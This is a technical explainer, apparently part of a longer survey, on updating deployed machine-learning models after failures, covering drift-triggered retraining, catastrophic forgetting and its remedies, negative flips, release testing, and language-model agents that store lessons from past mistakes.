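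The table gives each model's ROC AUC, which measures how well it ranks failures above non-failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The brackets give the number of retrainings, then the number of labels needed, each as a percentage of the figure for periodic retraining.

| Update rule | Backblaze | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Every period | 0.96 (100, 100) | 0.83 (100, 100) | 0.62 (100, 100) |
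| Alarm, all features | 0.96 (100, 100) | 0.83 (86, 87) | 0.58 (0, 0) |
| Alarm, important features | 0.95 (78, 72) | 0.81 (89, 84) | 0.61 (35, 35) |
| Alarm, PCA | 0.96 (95, 95) | 0.83 (95, 89) | 0.60 (25, 20) |

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues conclude that drift alarms reduce costs without compromising accuracy, but the savings were small on two of the three datasets. Where an alarm matched the score of periodic retraining, it saved at most 5% of the labels on Backblaze and 13% on Google. The test on important features saved 28% of the Backblaze labels but lowered the score by 0.01, which may be worthwhile if labels are expensive. The researchers repeated the experiments with ten random seeds but report no spread for these scores, so a difference of 0.01 could be noise.

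The savings on the Alibaba data were much larger, but the model was only slightly better than chance under any rule. The PCA alarm needed a fifth of the labels that periodic retraining did and achieved half the improvement. It also had the study's highest improvement per label, which shows why such a ratio is a weak way to judge a trigger: a rule that does very little can score well.

The test on all features raised an alarm every month on Backblaze and never on Alibaba. Its detection accuracy in a separate evaluation did not predict this, so Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues advise teams to try several detectors on their own system before choosing one. They also found that the share of features that had changed, which is commonly monitored, did not distinguish harmful periods from harmless ones.

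### A trigger based on "expected utility"

Some triggers don't weigh costs, even though their names suggest they do. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) presents two detectors that calculate an "expected utility" score between 0 and 1 and call for retraining when it exceeds 0.5. The score doesn't include the cost of an error or of retraining.

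One of the detectors, CFPT, takes the new cases on which the deployed model is at least 90% confident and treats the model's predictions as correct labels. It trains a small classifier on the original data for five rounds, then trains a copy on the newly labelled cases for five more. The score is the average gap between the F1 values from the two training stages, and a large gap suggests that the new data differ from the old. The other detector, TabAutoDrift, trains a neural network to learn the structure of the new data without labels, then measures how this changes the network's performance on the original data.

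Tziouvaras and colleagues created drift by adding classes that were new to the deployed model. A location model trained on Bluetooth signals from ten positions received 30 batches, ten of which included signals from new positions. A model that recognises faults in wireless links received eight batches, five of which included new kinds of fault.

| Detector | Location: drifts found (of 10) | Location: false alarms (of 20) | Links: drifts found (of 5) | Links: false alarms (of 3) |
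|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabAutoDrift | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| CFPT | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DDM | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| CUSUM | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| ADWIN | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The new detectors did best, but the comparison puts DDM at a disadvantage. DDM normally monitors a model's errors, but none of the detectors could use new labels, so DDM received only the model's uncertainty. Eight batches are also too few to rank detectors on the link data.

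Tziouvaras and colleagues did label the new batches for the evaluation, to measure how much retraining would improve the F1 score. When they weighted each decision by this improvement, TabAutoDrift's lead shrank. On the location data, it scored 4.4 and ADWIN scored 4.0, although ADWIN had missed four drifts and raised four false alarms. Operators care most about the drifts that retraining would repair, but a count of hits and misses weights all drifts equally.

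These detectors can raise an alarm without labels, but updating the model still requires them, because a model trained to recognize ten positions cannot learn an eleventh from its own predictions. The study leaves both labeling the new signals and retraining the model to the operator.

### Drift-triggered updates in hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied the whole process from detecting drift to updating the model. They simulated deployment with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Each day, their model predicted whether a patient on a general ward would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then monitored it from March 2019 to August 2020 by applying MMD to its outputs over a moving 14-day window.

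Similar changes in blood testing had different effects. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the monitor detected no shift. When another hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a test for heart failure, the monitor detected a shift, and the model's ROC AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but the moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

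When the monitor detected a shift, Subasri and colleagues trained the existing model further on recent patients. This worked better than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings included a 120-day updating window and the latest 60 days of data, which left time for labels to arrive. Training for too long on the new data caused catastrophic forgetting. They seem to have chosen these settings using data from the same period they used to compare the strategies, which would make the results look better than they should.

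Drift-triggered updating reportedly raised the ROC AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model that was never updated. That gain is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had been perfect, the old one could have scored at most 0.56, barely above chance. The paper gives the original model scores of 0.75 to 0.87 across the main groups of diagnoses. The 0.44 may be a misprint or in different units. The study is reasonable evidence that updates helped in this simulation, but not of how much.

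### When the model's decisions shape its training data

An update can go wrong even when the alarm was correct and retraining was appropriate, because the old model's decisions affected the new training data. If those decisions influenced which cases were labeled, the labels can bias the next model as well as the measured error rate.

Suppose a new pattern appears in 1,000 payments a week, of which 200 are fraudulent. The model flags 100 of them, and investigators confirm 20 frauds. Cardholders report half of the 180 frauds that the model passed, and the team records the other 90 as genuine. Only 110 of the 1,000 payments are then labelled as fraud in the training data, a rate of 11% instead of the true 20%.

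If the team flags payments with a fraud probability above 15%, a model trained on these records will flag none of the payments that fit the pattern. The following week, investigators check none of these payments, cardholders report 100 frauds, and the recorded rate falls to 10%. Each new model's predictions match its own records, but the true rate stays at 20%. A failure class can therefore seem to shrink after an update only because fewer of its cases are recorded.

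Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a hospital model warns that a patient is likely to die and the staff save the patient, the record will contain high-risk signs followed by survival. A model trained on many such records may learn that the signs are harmless and stop giving the warning. Subasri and colleagues name feedback loops among the risks of continual learning, but they worked with historical records, so their model's predictions could not affect anyone's treatment.

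In a related test, updating on all patients worked better than updating only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had predicted would die. This is evidence against using a model's predictions to select its training cases. Using its confident predictions as training labels carries a similar risk, because the next model would be trained on confident mistakes as if they were correct.

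The random audit described earlier also helps here if the team trains the next model on the audited payments and keeps their weights. A hospital cannot withhold treatment to obtain clean labels, but it can record which patients were treated after a warning so that the team does not mistake a successful treatment for a false alarm.

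## Updating the model's weights without losing what it knew

A team that retrains a model after a failure wants the new version to handle that failure and still do everything else at least as well as before. Training on the failures usually repairs them, but it can damage the rest, because a neural network uses the same weights for many different cases. (Some systems leave the weights alone and store lessons as text instead.)

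### Turning failures into training examples

A record of a failure contains an input and a wrong output, but training needs the right output. For the fraud model, the team only has to relabel each purchase in a missed burst as fraud. It should also add genuine payments that look similar, such as several quick orders by one honest customer, or the new model may block those too.

A robot's failures are harder to use, because a "failed" label doesn't show what the robot should have done. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two common remedies. A person can take over when the robot errs, which records a correct action in the situation where the robot went wrong. Or the robot can keep trying while a reward scores each attempt. More data does not guarantee progress, since a robot may collect more of the grasps it already makes well. Luo and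 colleagues cite evidence that self-collected data often bring modest gains, which level off and can reverse.

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds the missing examples in simulation. A vision-language model uses video of a failed attempt to identify the earliest error and its likely cause. Software then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies the conditions linked to the failure, such as the position of a cup. It adapts recordings of earlier successes to these scenes and keeps only the simulated attempts that succeed. For a fruit-picking task, 24 real recordings led to 500 simulated attempts, of which 410 went into the training set. The robot's control model trains on these and the original real demonstrations, then practises in the simulated scenes by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

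### Why training on failures alone causes forgetting

Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. Cases absent from those examples don't influence the step, so it can increase the error on them.

A toy fraud model shows the effect. It adds up one weight for each feature a payment has and flags the payment if the total is above zero. The weights are −1 for "small", −1 for "online" and 0 for "rapid", meaning soon after another payment. A fraudulent purchase that is small, online and rapid scores −2, so the model misses it. An ordinary online grocery order that is small but not rapid also scores −2, so the model correctly leaves it unflagged.

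Suppose the team then trains on bursts alone until they score 2. Every burst has all three features, so the three weights rise by 1.33 each. This raises the grocery order's score by 2.67 to 0.67, and the model starts to block groceries, the same process that causes catastrophic forgetting in large networks with billions of weights.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that language models should be expected to forget after even a few training steps on a small dataset. The size of the loss varies widely among the earlier studies listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 2% in one study and about 10% in another. The paper also lists a study that found training had changed which task the model inferred it was facing, without erasing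 the underlying ability.

### Replay of old examples

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If the toy model's training set also contains grocery orders labelled as genuine, raising the "small" and "online" weights increases the error on those orders, so training puts most of the change on "rapid". Weights of −1, −1 and 4 give bursts a score of 2 and leave grocery orders at −2.

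Yu and colleagues tested this by removing the real demonstrations from F4R's training. Across four tasks, success under ordinary conditions fell from 93.75% to 85%. Under the conditions that had caused failures, it fell from 90% to 86.25%. The drop was larger on what the robot could already do, as expected from forgetting, but with 20 trials per task, it amounts to only seven trials out of 80.

Replaying a random sample of old data during retraining protects common cases better than rare ones. If a kind of payment that the model was corrected on makes up one payment in 100,000, a replay set of 100,000 random payments will contain about one example of it. A team that wants its old corrections to last has to deliberately include examples of each kind of case it corrected.

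Replay also requires more computation as a model's history grows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out that the model has to rehearse an ever larger collection of data, and that language models go through several kinds of training, each with its own data to preserve. Sometimes the old data are no longer available. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) instead has the model generate its own replay examples, but the model may then rehearse its mistakes as well.

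### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, needs no old examples during the update. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier cases:

total loss = loss on the new cases + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures its importance. Before the update, the team calculates Fᵢ by measuring, for each old case, how sensitive the log-probability of the output is to a small change in the weight, then averaging the squares of these sensitivities.

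In the toy model, most old payments were small or online and few were rapid, so the Fisher values might be 9, 9 and 1. Training then raises the burst score by 4 points at the lowest penalty by adding 0.36 each to the weights for "small" and "online" and 3.27 to the weight for "rapid". The grocery order then scores −1.27, and the model still passes it.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores two numbers per weight, its old value and its Fisher value, and no old records. But its penalty on changes treats each weight separately, so it can miss the damage from changing weights that matter in combination, and the Fisher values become less reliable as the model moves away from its old weights. A high λ, which strengthens the penalty, also makes new failures harder to correct.

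### Distillation from the old model

Distillation protects the model's outputs instead of its weights. The team runs the old model on a set of cases and trains the new one to give similar probabilities, which requires no correct labels. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. If the old model gave a payment a 10% chance of fraud and the new one gives it 12%, the KL divergence is about 0.002. If the new one gives it 40%, it is about 0.23. Adding this quantity to the training loss discourages large changes. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* reports that, with suitable settings, such a penalty greatly reduced the loss of general knowledge while the model learned the new task just as well.

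The choice of training answers also affects how much a model changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task while hardly changing its scores on these benchmarks, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

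Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. For the image task, they also calculated the correct labels that required the least change from the old model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A team correcting a chatbot could apply this by choosing the correct answer closest to what the model would have written. The fraud model offers less choice because each payment has one correct label.

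In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in both Llama and Qwen models, which they attribute to training on the model's own outputs. It is less certain whether KL divergence is the underlying cause. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) note that Chen and colleagues found it a limited and inconsistent predictor of forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

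### Changing only part of the weights

Another approach freezes most of the model. LoRA, the most popular version, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. It trains few numbers, but they affect every input, so the model can still get worse at things it could already do.

Lin and colleagues wanted each update to affect only related inputs. They replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model reads a small selection for each word or part of a word. When a new fact arrives, their method gives each slot a score:

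score = (slot's share of the reads for this fact) × ln((B + 1)/(b + 1))

B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that every background batch used scores zero, because ln(1) = 0. A slot that only nine used has its share multiplied by 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts to models with about 1.3 billion weights, then measured the effect on a separate question set, NaturalQuestions. Scores on it fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but by only 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. The test was severe because the models trained on one fact at a time. The researchers also used a different training algorithm for the sparse method because it performed best there, and this further reduced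 forgetting.

*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate implementation of the sparse method on a smaller Qwen model. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of their starting values. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced larger gains on the exam but caused more forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting with sparse updates and severe losses in mathematical reasoning after full fine-tuning. The method works only on models with memory layers, so operators would have to add these layers to most deployed models first.

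### Two rounds of learning in F4R

F4R combines several of these protections and repeats the update as new failures appear. Yu and colleagues ran two cycles on two tasks, putting fruit in a basket and placing a cup on a coaster. After each cycle, they redeployed the robot and used its new failures for the next one.

| Task | Before | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in basket | 65% | 100% | 95% |
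| Cup on coaster | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 62.5% | 75% | 92.5% |

The average rose by 30 points, but it doesn't show that performance on the cup task fell after the first cycle. Yu and colleagues suggest that an update meant to fix particular failures can expose or introduce others. A team that stopped after one cycle would have had a higher average but possibly a robot that was worse at handling cups.

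The paper doesn't say how many trials this test used. If it followed the paper's standard protocol of 20 real trials per task, the fall from 60% to 50% was a difference of two trials. Even if the true success rate had stayed at 60%, 20 trials would produce ten or fewer successes about a quarter of the time. Under the same protocol, the overall gain would be from 25 successes in 40 trials to 37, which is much harder to explain by chance. But the test had no comparison group, such as a robot that received the same amount of extra training without the failure data.

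In F4R's main experiment, which ran 20 trials on each of four tasks under failure conditions, the original robot succeeded 26.25% of the time. Training on an hour of new human demonstrations raised this to 71.25%, training on broadly varied simulations raised it to 77.5%, and F4R raised it to 90%. F4R's training targeted these conditions, so the result shows that it repaired known weaknesses.

All the tasks took place on a table, mostly with rigid objects. The first diagnosis was right in 69 of 80 failed trials, and most of the errors left after a second attempt involved small camera shifts. Yu and colleagues report success rates for whole tasks, so their results don't show how often a particular failure returned after it was corrected.

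### Negative flips

An average can hide this kind of damage within a single task too. A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Over N test cases, the negative flip rate is

NFR = (number of cases that were right before and are wrong now) / N

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 cases. It could have fixed 20 and broken none, but it could also have produced this result:

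| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 5% of all cases but introduced errors in another 3% that the old model had handled correctly, so the negative flip rate is 3%. More than a third of the remaining errors are new. At the fraud model's volume of 50,000 payments a week, a 3% negative flip rate means 1,500 new mistakes weekly. If some of them belong to a failure class that the team corrected last year, the update has made an old failure recur even though overall accuracy improved.

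Published rates divide either by all cases or, as Sheng and Lu do, by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 30/900, or 3.3%, in this example. The two rates differ much more when the old version was often wrong. Sheng and Lu compared Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the new model failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly. That is 29.3% by their definition and 12.2% of all the questions. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old model got fewer than half the questions right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which both models did well, the new model failed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that the old one had solved.

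Customers who rent a model from another company face the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models used to judge whether a document answers a search query. Newer versions got wrong some judgements that older versions had got right, and the paper calls the assumption that a new version is a drop-in replacement "fundamentally flawed". Replacing a component around the model can do similar damage. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the queries that go wrong when an operator swaps the search component of a question-answering system.

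### Training for compatible updates

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an early study of the problem in image recognition, introduced the negative flip rate. It compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. Retraining from scratch therefore causes errors on some cases the old model got right, even when the network design and training data stay the same.

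Ordinary distillation reduces this, but it also encourages the new model to copy the old one's mistakes. EWC has a similar drawback. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, puts more weight on cases that the old model got right:

total loss = usual loss + Σᵢ (α + β × cᵢ) × Dᵢ

Dᵢ is the distance between the two models' outputs for case i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. When α is zero, the old model has no influence on the cases it got wrong, so the new model can correct them. The table gives results for retraining the same kind of network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

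| Training method | Error rate of new model | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on labels the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles (old and new) | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks, did better but needed about 16 times as many weights. Giving more emphasis in training to the cases that the old model had got right helped little on its own.

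*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to language models that companies have fine-tuned for their own tasks. When the underlying model changes, the method trains a small adapter one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the adapter already predicts the correct token, training keeps it close to the new model. Otherwise, training pulls the adapter towards the old model. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. *MUSCLE* also counts cases in which both versions are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

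Operators who cannot retrain the model can keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates, sending 10% of requests to the old model. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one test, did not change in another and rose by 1.8 points (about three problems out of 164) in the third. They chose which warning signals to use after seeing the results, so an operator would probably do worse. Each request sent to the old model also risks losing something the new version had learned to do.

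*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a more limited update, which can withhold an answer but never replace it. The team sets the threshold for withholding using separate test cases, to limit how many correct answers the system loses.

An update that causes no negative flips on ordinary cases may still make the model easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the old version withstood small, deliberate changes to the input but the new one does not, a weakness that fraudsters look for.

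### Checks before and during release

None of these training methods guarantees a safe update, so the team has to test the new version before it replaces the old one. The team can use a permanent test set of past failures to check whether old corrections still hold. Each entry needs the full input, the correct output and the failure class. The set should also include harmless cases that resemble each failure, because otherwise a fraud model could pass by flagging everything.

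The fewer the test cases, the less a perfect score shows about the model's failure rate. If the new version handles all 20 test cases in a class correctly, its true failure rate on that class could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 200 cases, the limit is about 1.5%. Both figures assume that the test cases represent the inputs the model will receive.

A broad regression test checks for damage elsewhere. The team runs both versions on the same large sample of ordinary cases and examines the negative flips in each important group, because 30 flips on one shopping platform are more worrying than 30 spread across all customers. Using the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point gain runs from about 0.25 to 3.75 points, but it would include zero if each version were tested on a separate sample of 1,000.

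The new version can then run alongside the old one in a shadow deployment, where both receive the live payments but only the old version's decisions take effect. This can reveal faults that stored test cases miss, such as a live data feed in the wrong format.

A shadow run also reduces the number of labels needed to compare two versions of a fraud model. Exactly one version is right about each payment they disagree on, and the payments they agree on do not affect the difference in their accuracy. In the example, they disagree on 8% of payments, or 4,000 a week. Checking a random 400 of these would estimate the accuracy gain to within about 0.8 points, whereas sampling from all payments would take about 5,300 labels for the same precision. A shadow run cannot show how customers and fraudsters will react to the new model's decisions, because those decisions are not applied.

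The team needs a gradual rollout. It might give the new version to 1% of cardholders, chosen at random, then 10%, then everyone, and return to the old version if errors rise. Early stages limit the harm from common faults but reveal little about rare ones. If a fault affects one payment in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 payments for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. That would take 60 weeks at 1% of the traffic and about four days at full traffic. A release can therefore pass every early stage and still introduce a fault, as one Waymo release did, so monitoring has to continue after the rollout ends.

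### How a failure test set loses its value

A team that collects failures will want to use them for both training and testing, but once the model has trained on a case, a correct answer may show only that it has memorised it. A fraud model could learn the merchants and amounts in 200 recorded bursts of fraud and still miss the next burst at a new shop.

The team should therefore set aside some of the failures for testing before training begins. It has to split them by incident, because the purchases in one burst are so similar that training on half of them would make the other half too easy a test. Copies of the test failures can also enter the training data in other ways, such as through a replay set drawn from the same records.

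Held-out test cases become less reliable with repeated use, even if the model never trains on them. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate models on 100 held-out failures and releases the one with the best score. If every candidate would really handle 80% of such failures, and their scores vary independently, the best will score about 87% on average. The extra seven points are luck and will disappear after release. Engineers who study each failed test case and adjust the training data to fix it also inflate the score, but more slowly.

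The team can keep the test useful by setting aside some new failures from deployment before anyone trains on them. It can also vary old cases, for example by moving a burst to another platform and changing the amounts. Cases already used in training are still worth running, because a model that fails one has lost the correction.

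## Agents that store lessons from their failures

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system and using each result to choose the next step. An operator can correct such an agent without updating the model's weights. After a failure, a model writes down what went wrong, and software adds this lesson to the agent's input on later tasks. The lesson can't overwrite an old skill because the weights stay the same, and a person can read, edit or delete it. But it helps only if it is correct, reaches the agent at the right moment and still applies then.

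### From failure to lesson

Suppose an agent handles disputed card payments. It sends a refund, the payment service times out, and the agent sends the refund again. The first refund had gone through, so the customer is paid twice. To prevent a repeat, the system has to record the failure, diagnose it, write a lesson and retrieve that lesson for a similar task. Each step can go wrong:

- **Record.** The agent's log shows a timeout followed by a successful refund. An agent that judges its own work would probably store this as a success.
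- **Diagnose.** The model may blame the short timeout and advise waiting longer. That would make double refunds rarer, which hides the real mistake: the agent never checked whether the first refund had gone through.
- **Write.** "Check for duplicate refunds on hotel bookings" is too narrow, while "never resend a refund" would leave some customers unpaid.
- **Retrieve.** Software often searches for lessons when a task begins, by comparing descriptions. The next case may arrive as a cancelled subscription, with no mention of a timeout because none has happened yet.

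A correct lesson can also go out of date. Suppose the lesson is to check the refund's status and resend the refund if no status appears. If the payment service later starts taking ten minutes to update the status, following the lesson will cause double refunds. This is concept drift, which can affect a written rule as easily as a trained model.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, describe REPAIR, a system that carries out these steps for a Vietnamese AI tutor. They are a different group from the one behind D3M. REPAIR extends an earlier method, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), and uses one small model, Qwen3-4B, for three jobs. The model first attempts a task, with all the stored lessons (the playbook) in its input, and cites the lessons it used. It then compares its answer with the correct one, suggests a cause for any error and tags each cited lesson as helpful, neutral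 or harmful. Finally, it edits the playbook.

REPAIR also keeps a separate store of past failures and consults up to five similar ones when it diagnoses a new error. A failure enters this store only if an external check finds that the answer was wrong. This prevents false records, but the diagnosis still comes from the model.

### A playbook that only grows

Old lessons can do harm if nobody removes them. Nguyen and colleagues used FiNER, a test of labelling numbers in financial documents, to evaluate a version of ACE that could only add lessons. After 1,000 training tasks, its playbook held 919 lessons totalling about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on separate validation questions peaked at 57% after 150 tasks, then fell to 7%.

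At the end of the experiment, the agent gave no usable answer or the wrong number of labels in at least 90.6% of the validation samples, which accounted for most of its failures. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that irrelevant and competing rules made the instructions hard to follow. But the length of the input alone may have confused such a small model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. ACE normally includes some cleanup, so the result shows the danger of never deleting lessons and is not a fair measure of ACE.

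The researchers then compared several ways of maintaining the playbook. For each, they tested the version that had scored best on validation, so the add-only score below is much higher than 7%. Formula is a set of financial calculations.

| Method | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Add lessons only | 53.6% | 70.0% |
| Add and merge | 60.0% | 78.0% |
| All edits, including rewriting and deleting | 54.0% | 74.0% |
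| Add lessons, with the failure store | 57.9% | 78.0% |
| All edits, with the failure store | 59.7% | 80.5% |

Merging similar lessons worked better than allowing every kind of edit, unless the system also had the failure store. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once. Formula had only 200 test questions, so the gap between 78% and 80.5% is five questions. They have not yet tested the system on the Vietnamese school curriculum.

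### Related failures in DeepEdu-F

Adding a lesson after a failure may not prevent similar ones. In a 500-task run on Formula, Nguyen and colleagues confirmed 142 failures against the correct answers. Of these, 115 (81%) were followed by at least one related failure, despite the lessons added in between, and 73 were followed by at least five.

To decide which failures were related, the researchers used a model that turns each failure's error description and diagnosis into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

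similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two failures counted as related if their similarity was above 0.8.

Failures with similar descriptions can have different causes. "The agent used the wrong value in the formula" could describe a figure taken from the wrong year or one in the wrong units, and a lesson about years would not prevent a units error. The diagnoses may also be wrong, or be worded alike because the same model wrote them all. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often people would agree that two matched failures had the same cause.

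Each failure can match any later one, so even a low rate of chance matches could give a high percentage of failures a later match. If 3.7% of all pairs passed the threshold independently by chance, about 81% of the failures would have a later match. But only about a fifth would have five or more, compared with 51% in the actual run. The failures therefore seem to form large groups with similar descriptions, whether because they share a cause or because they are worded alike.

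The run also had no comparison run without lessons, so the 81% can't show whether the lessons reduced related failures. The researchers didn't count related failures again after adding REPAIR's improvements. The higher test accuracy means fewer errors overall, but it doesn't show which kinds of error became rarer.

### Whether a repair lasts

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether agents keep solving tasks they once failed. Its method, Self-Direction, stores each lesson in a small LoRA adapter rather than in text. After a failure, the model writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour, and software trains an adapter on them. The process takes about eight minutes on one GPU.

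Lessons stored as text can exceed the model's context limit. On one benchmark, the 101 failures produced about 362,000 tokens of corrective examples, more than the model's limit of 262,144. Storing the lessons in adapters avoids this problem, but people can't read an adapter as they can a written lesson. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for, so an operator who replaces that model has to create the adapters again.

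The study distinguishes two measures of success over k runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. If an agent has a probability p of solving a task in each independent run, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 97%, but the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is only 34%. Pass^k is the better measure for an operator who needs a repair to work every time.

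Kansal and colleagues collected 185 earlier mistakes and gave the agent each failed task three more times. They compared Self-Direction with retrying, in which the unchanged model tries again without a lesson. This comparison matters because an agent may fail a task through bad luck and solve it next time without having learned anything. Both methods allowed up to two full attempts each time the agent was given a task.

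The table shows how many tasks each method solved in all three encounters. GAIA tests research and general assistance, Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and Claw-Eval tests office tasks with simulated email, calendars and business services.

| Benchmark | Earlier mistakes | Solved every time by retrying | Solved every time with Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 101 | 7 | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44 | 6 | 7 |
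| Claw-Eval | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 185 | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |

The share of tasks solved every time nearly doubled, but 150 of the 185 tasks still weren't reliably solved. GAIA accounted for 13 of the 17 additional successes and Terminal-Bench for only one. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain is about 2 to 16 percentage points.

Most of Self-Direction's benefit came from more consistently solving tasks it had already solved once. Judging from the published percentages, retrying solved 42 tasks in the first encounter and Self-Direction solved 52. Retrying solved 43% of its tasks again in both later encounters, compared with 67% for Self-Direction.

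These encounters repeated the same tasks, which makes it easy to find the right lesson. An encounter also seems to count as solved if the agent fails on the first attempt and succeeds on the second. That is reasonable for a research question, but in deployment a failed first attempt can do harm that a second can't undo, such as refunding a customer twice.

In normal use, Self-Direction tries the unchanged model first and loads an adapter only after a failure. This preserves performance on tasks the model already handles well, but it lets the agent repeat an old mistake before it applies the lesson. The agent also has to detect the failure. The benchmarks provide a checker, but a deployed agent may have to rely on user complaints or its own judgement.

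### Finding the right lesson

A lesson for the wrong task can be worse than no lesson. On GAIA, when Kansal and colleagues deliberately loaded the least similar adapter after each failure, the agent recovered from only 9.6% of failures, fewer than when it just tried again. With the full Self-Direction method, it recovered from 27.7%. With a text file of accumulated lessons, it recovered from about 18%, roughly the same as with two plain retries.

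Lessons can still help with new tasks that are similar enough to the old ones. Researchers trained 28 adapters on failures from GAIA's easiest level and tested them on 86 harder tasks. The number solved rose from 35 to 44, while giving the unchanged model a second attempt raised it to 37.

*Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) studied how to choose among past experiences when an agent receives a mixture of tasks. Before each task, a language model called the router either selects an existing group of experiences or starts a new one and chooses how it will store what the agent learns. One option keeps the full history, another extracts written strategies, and three others build statistical models of numerical results.

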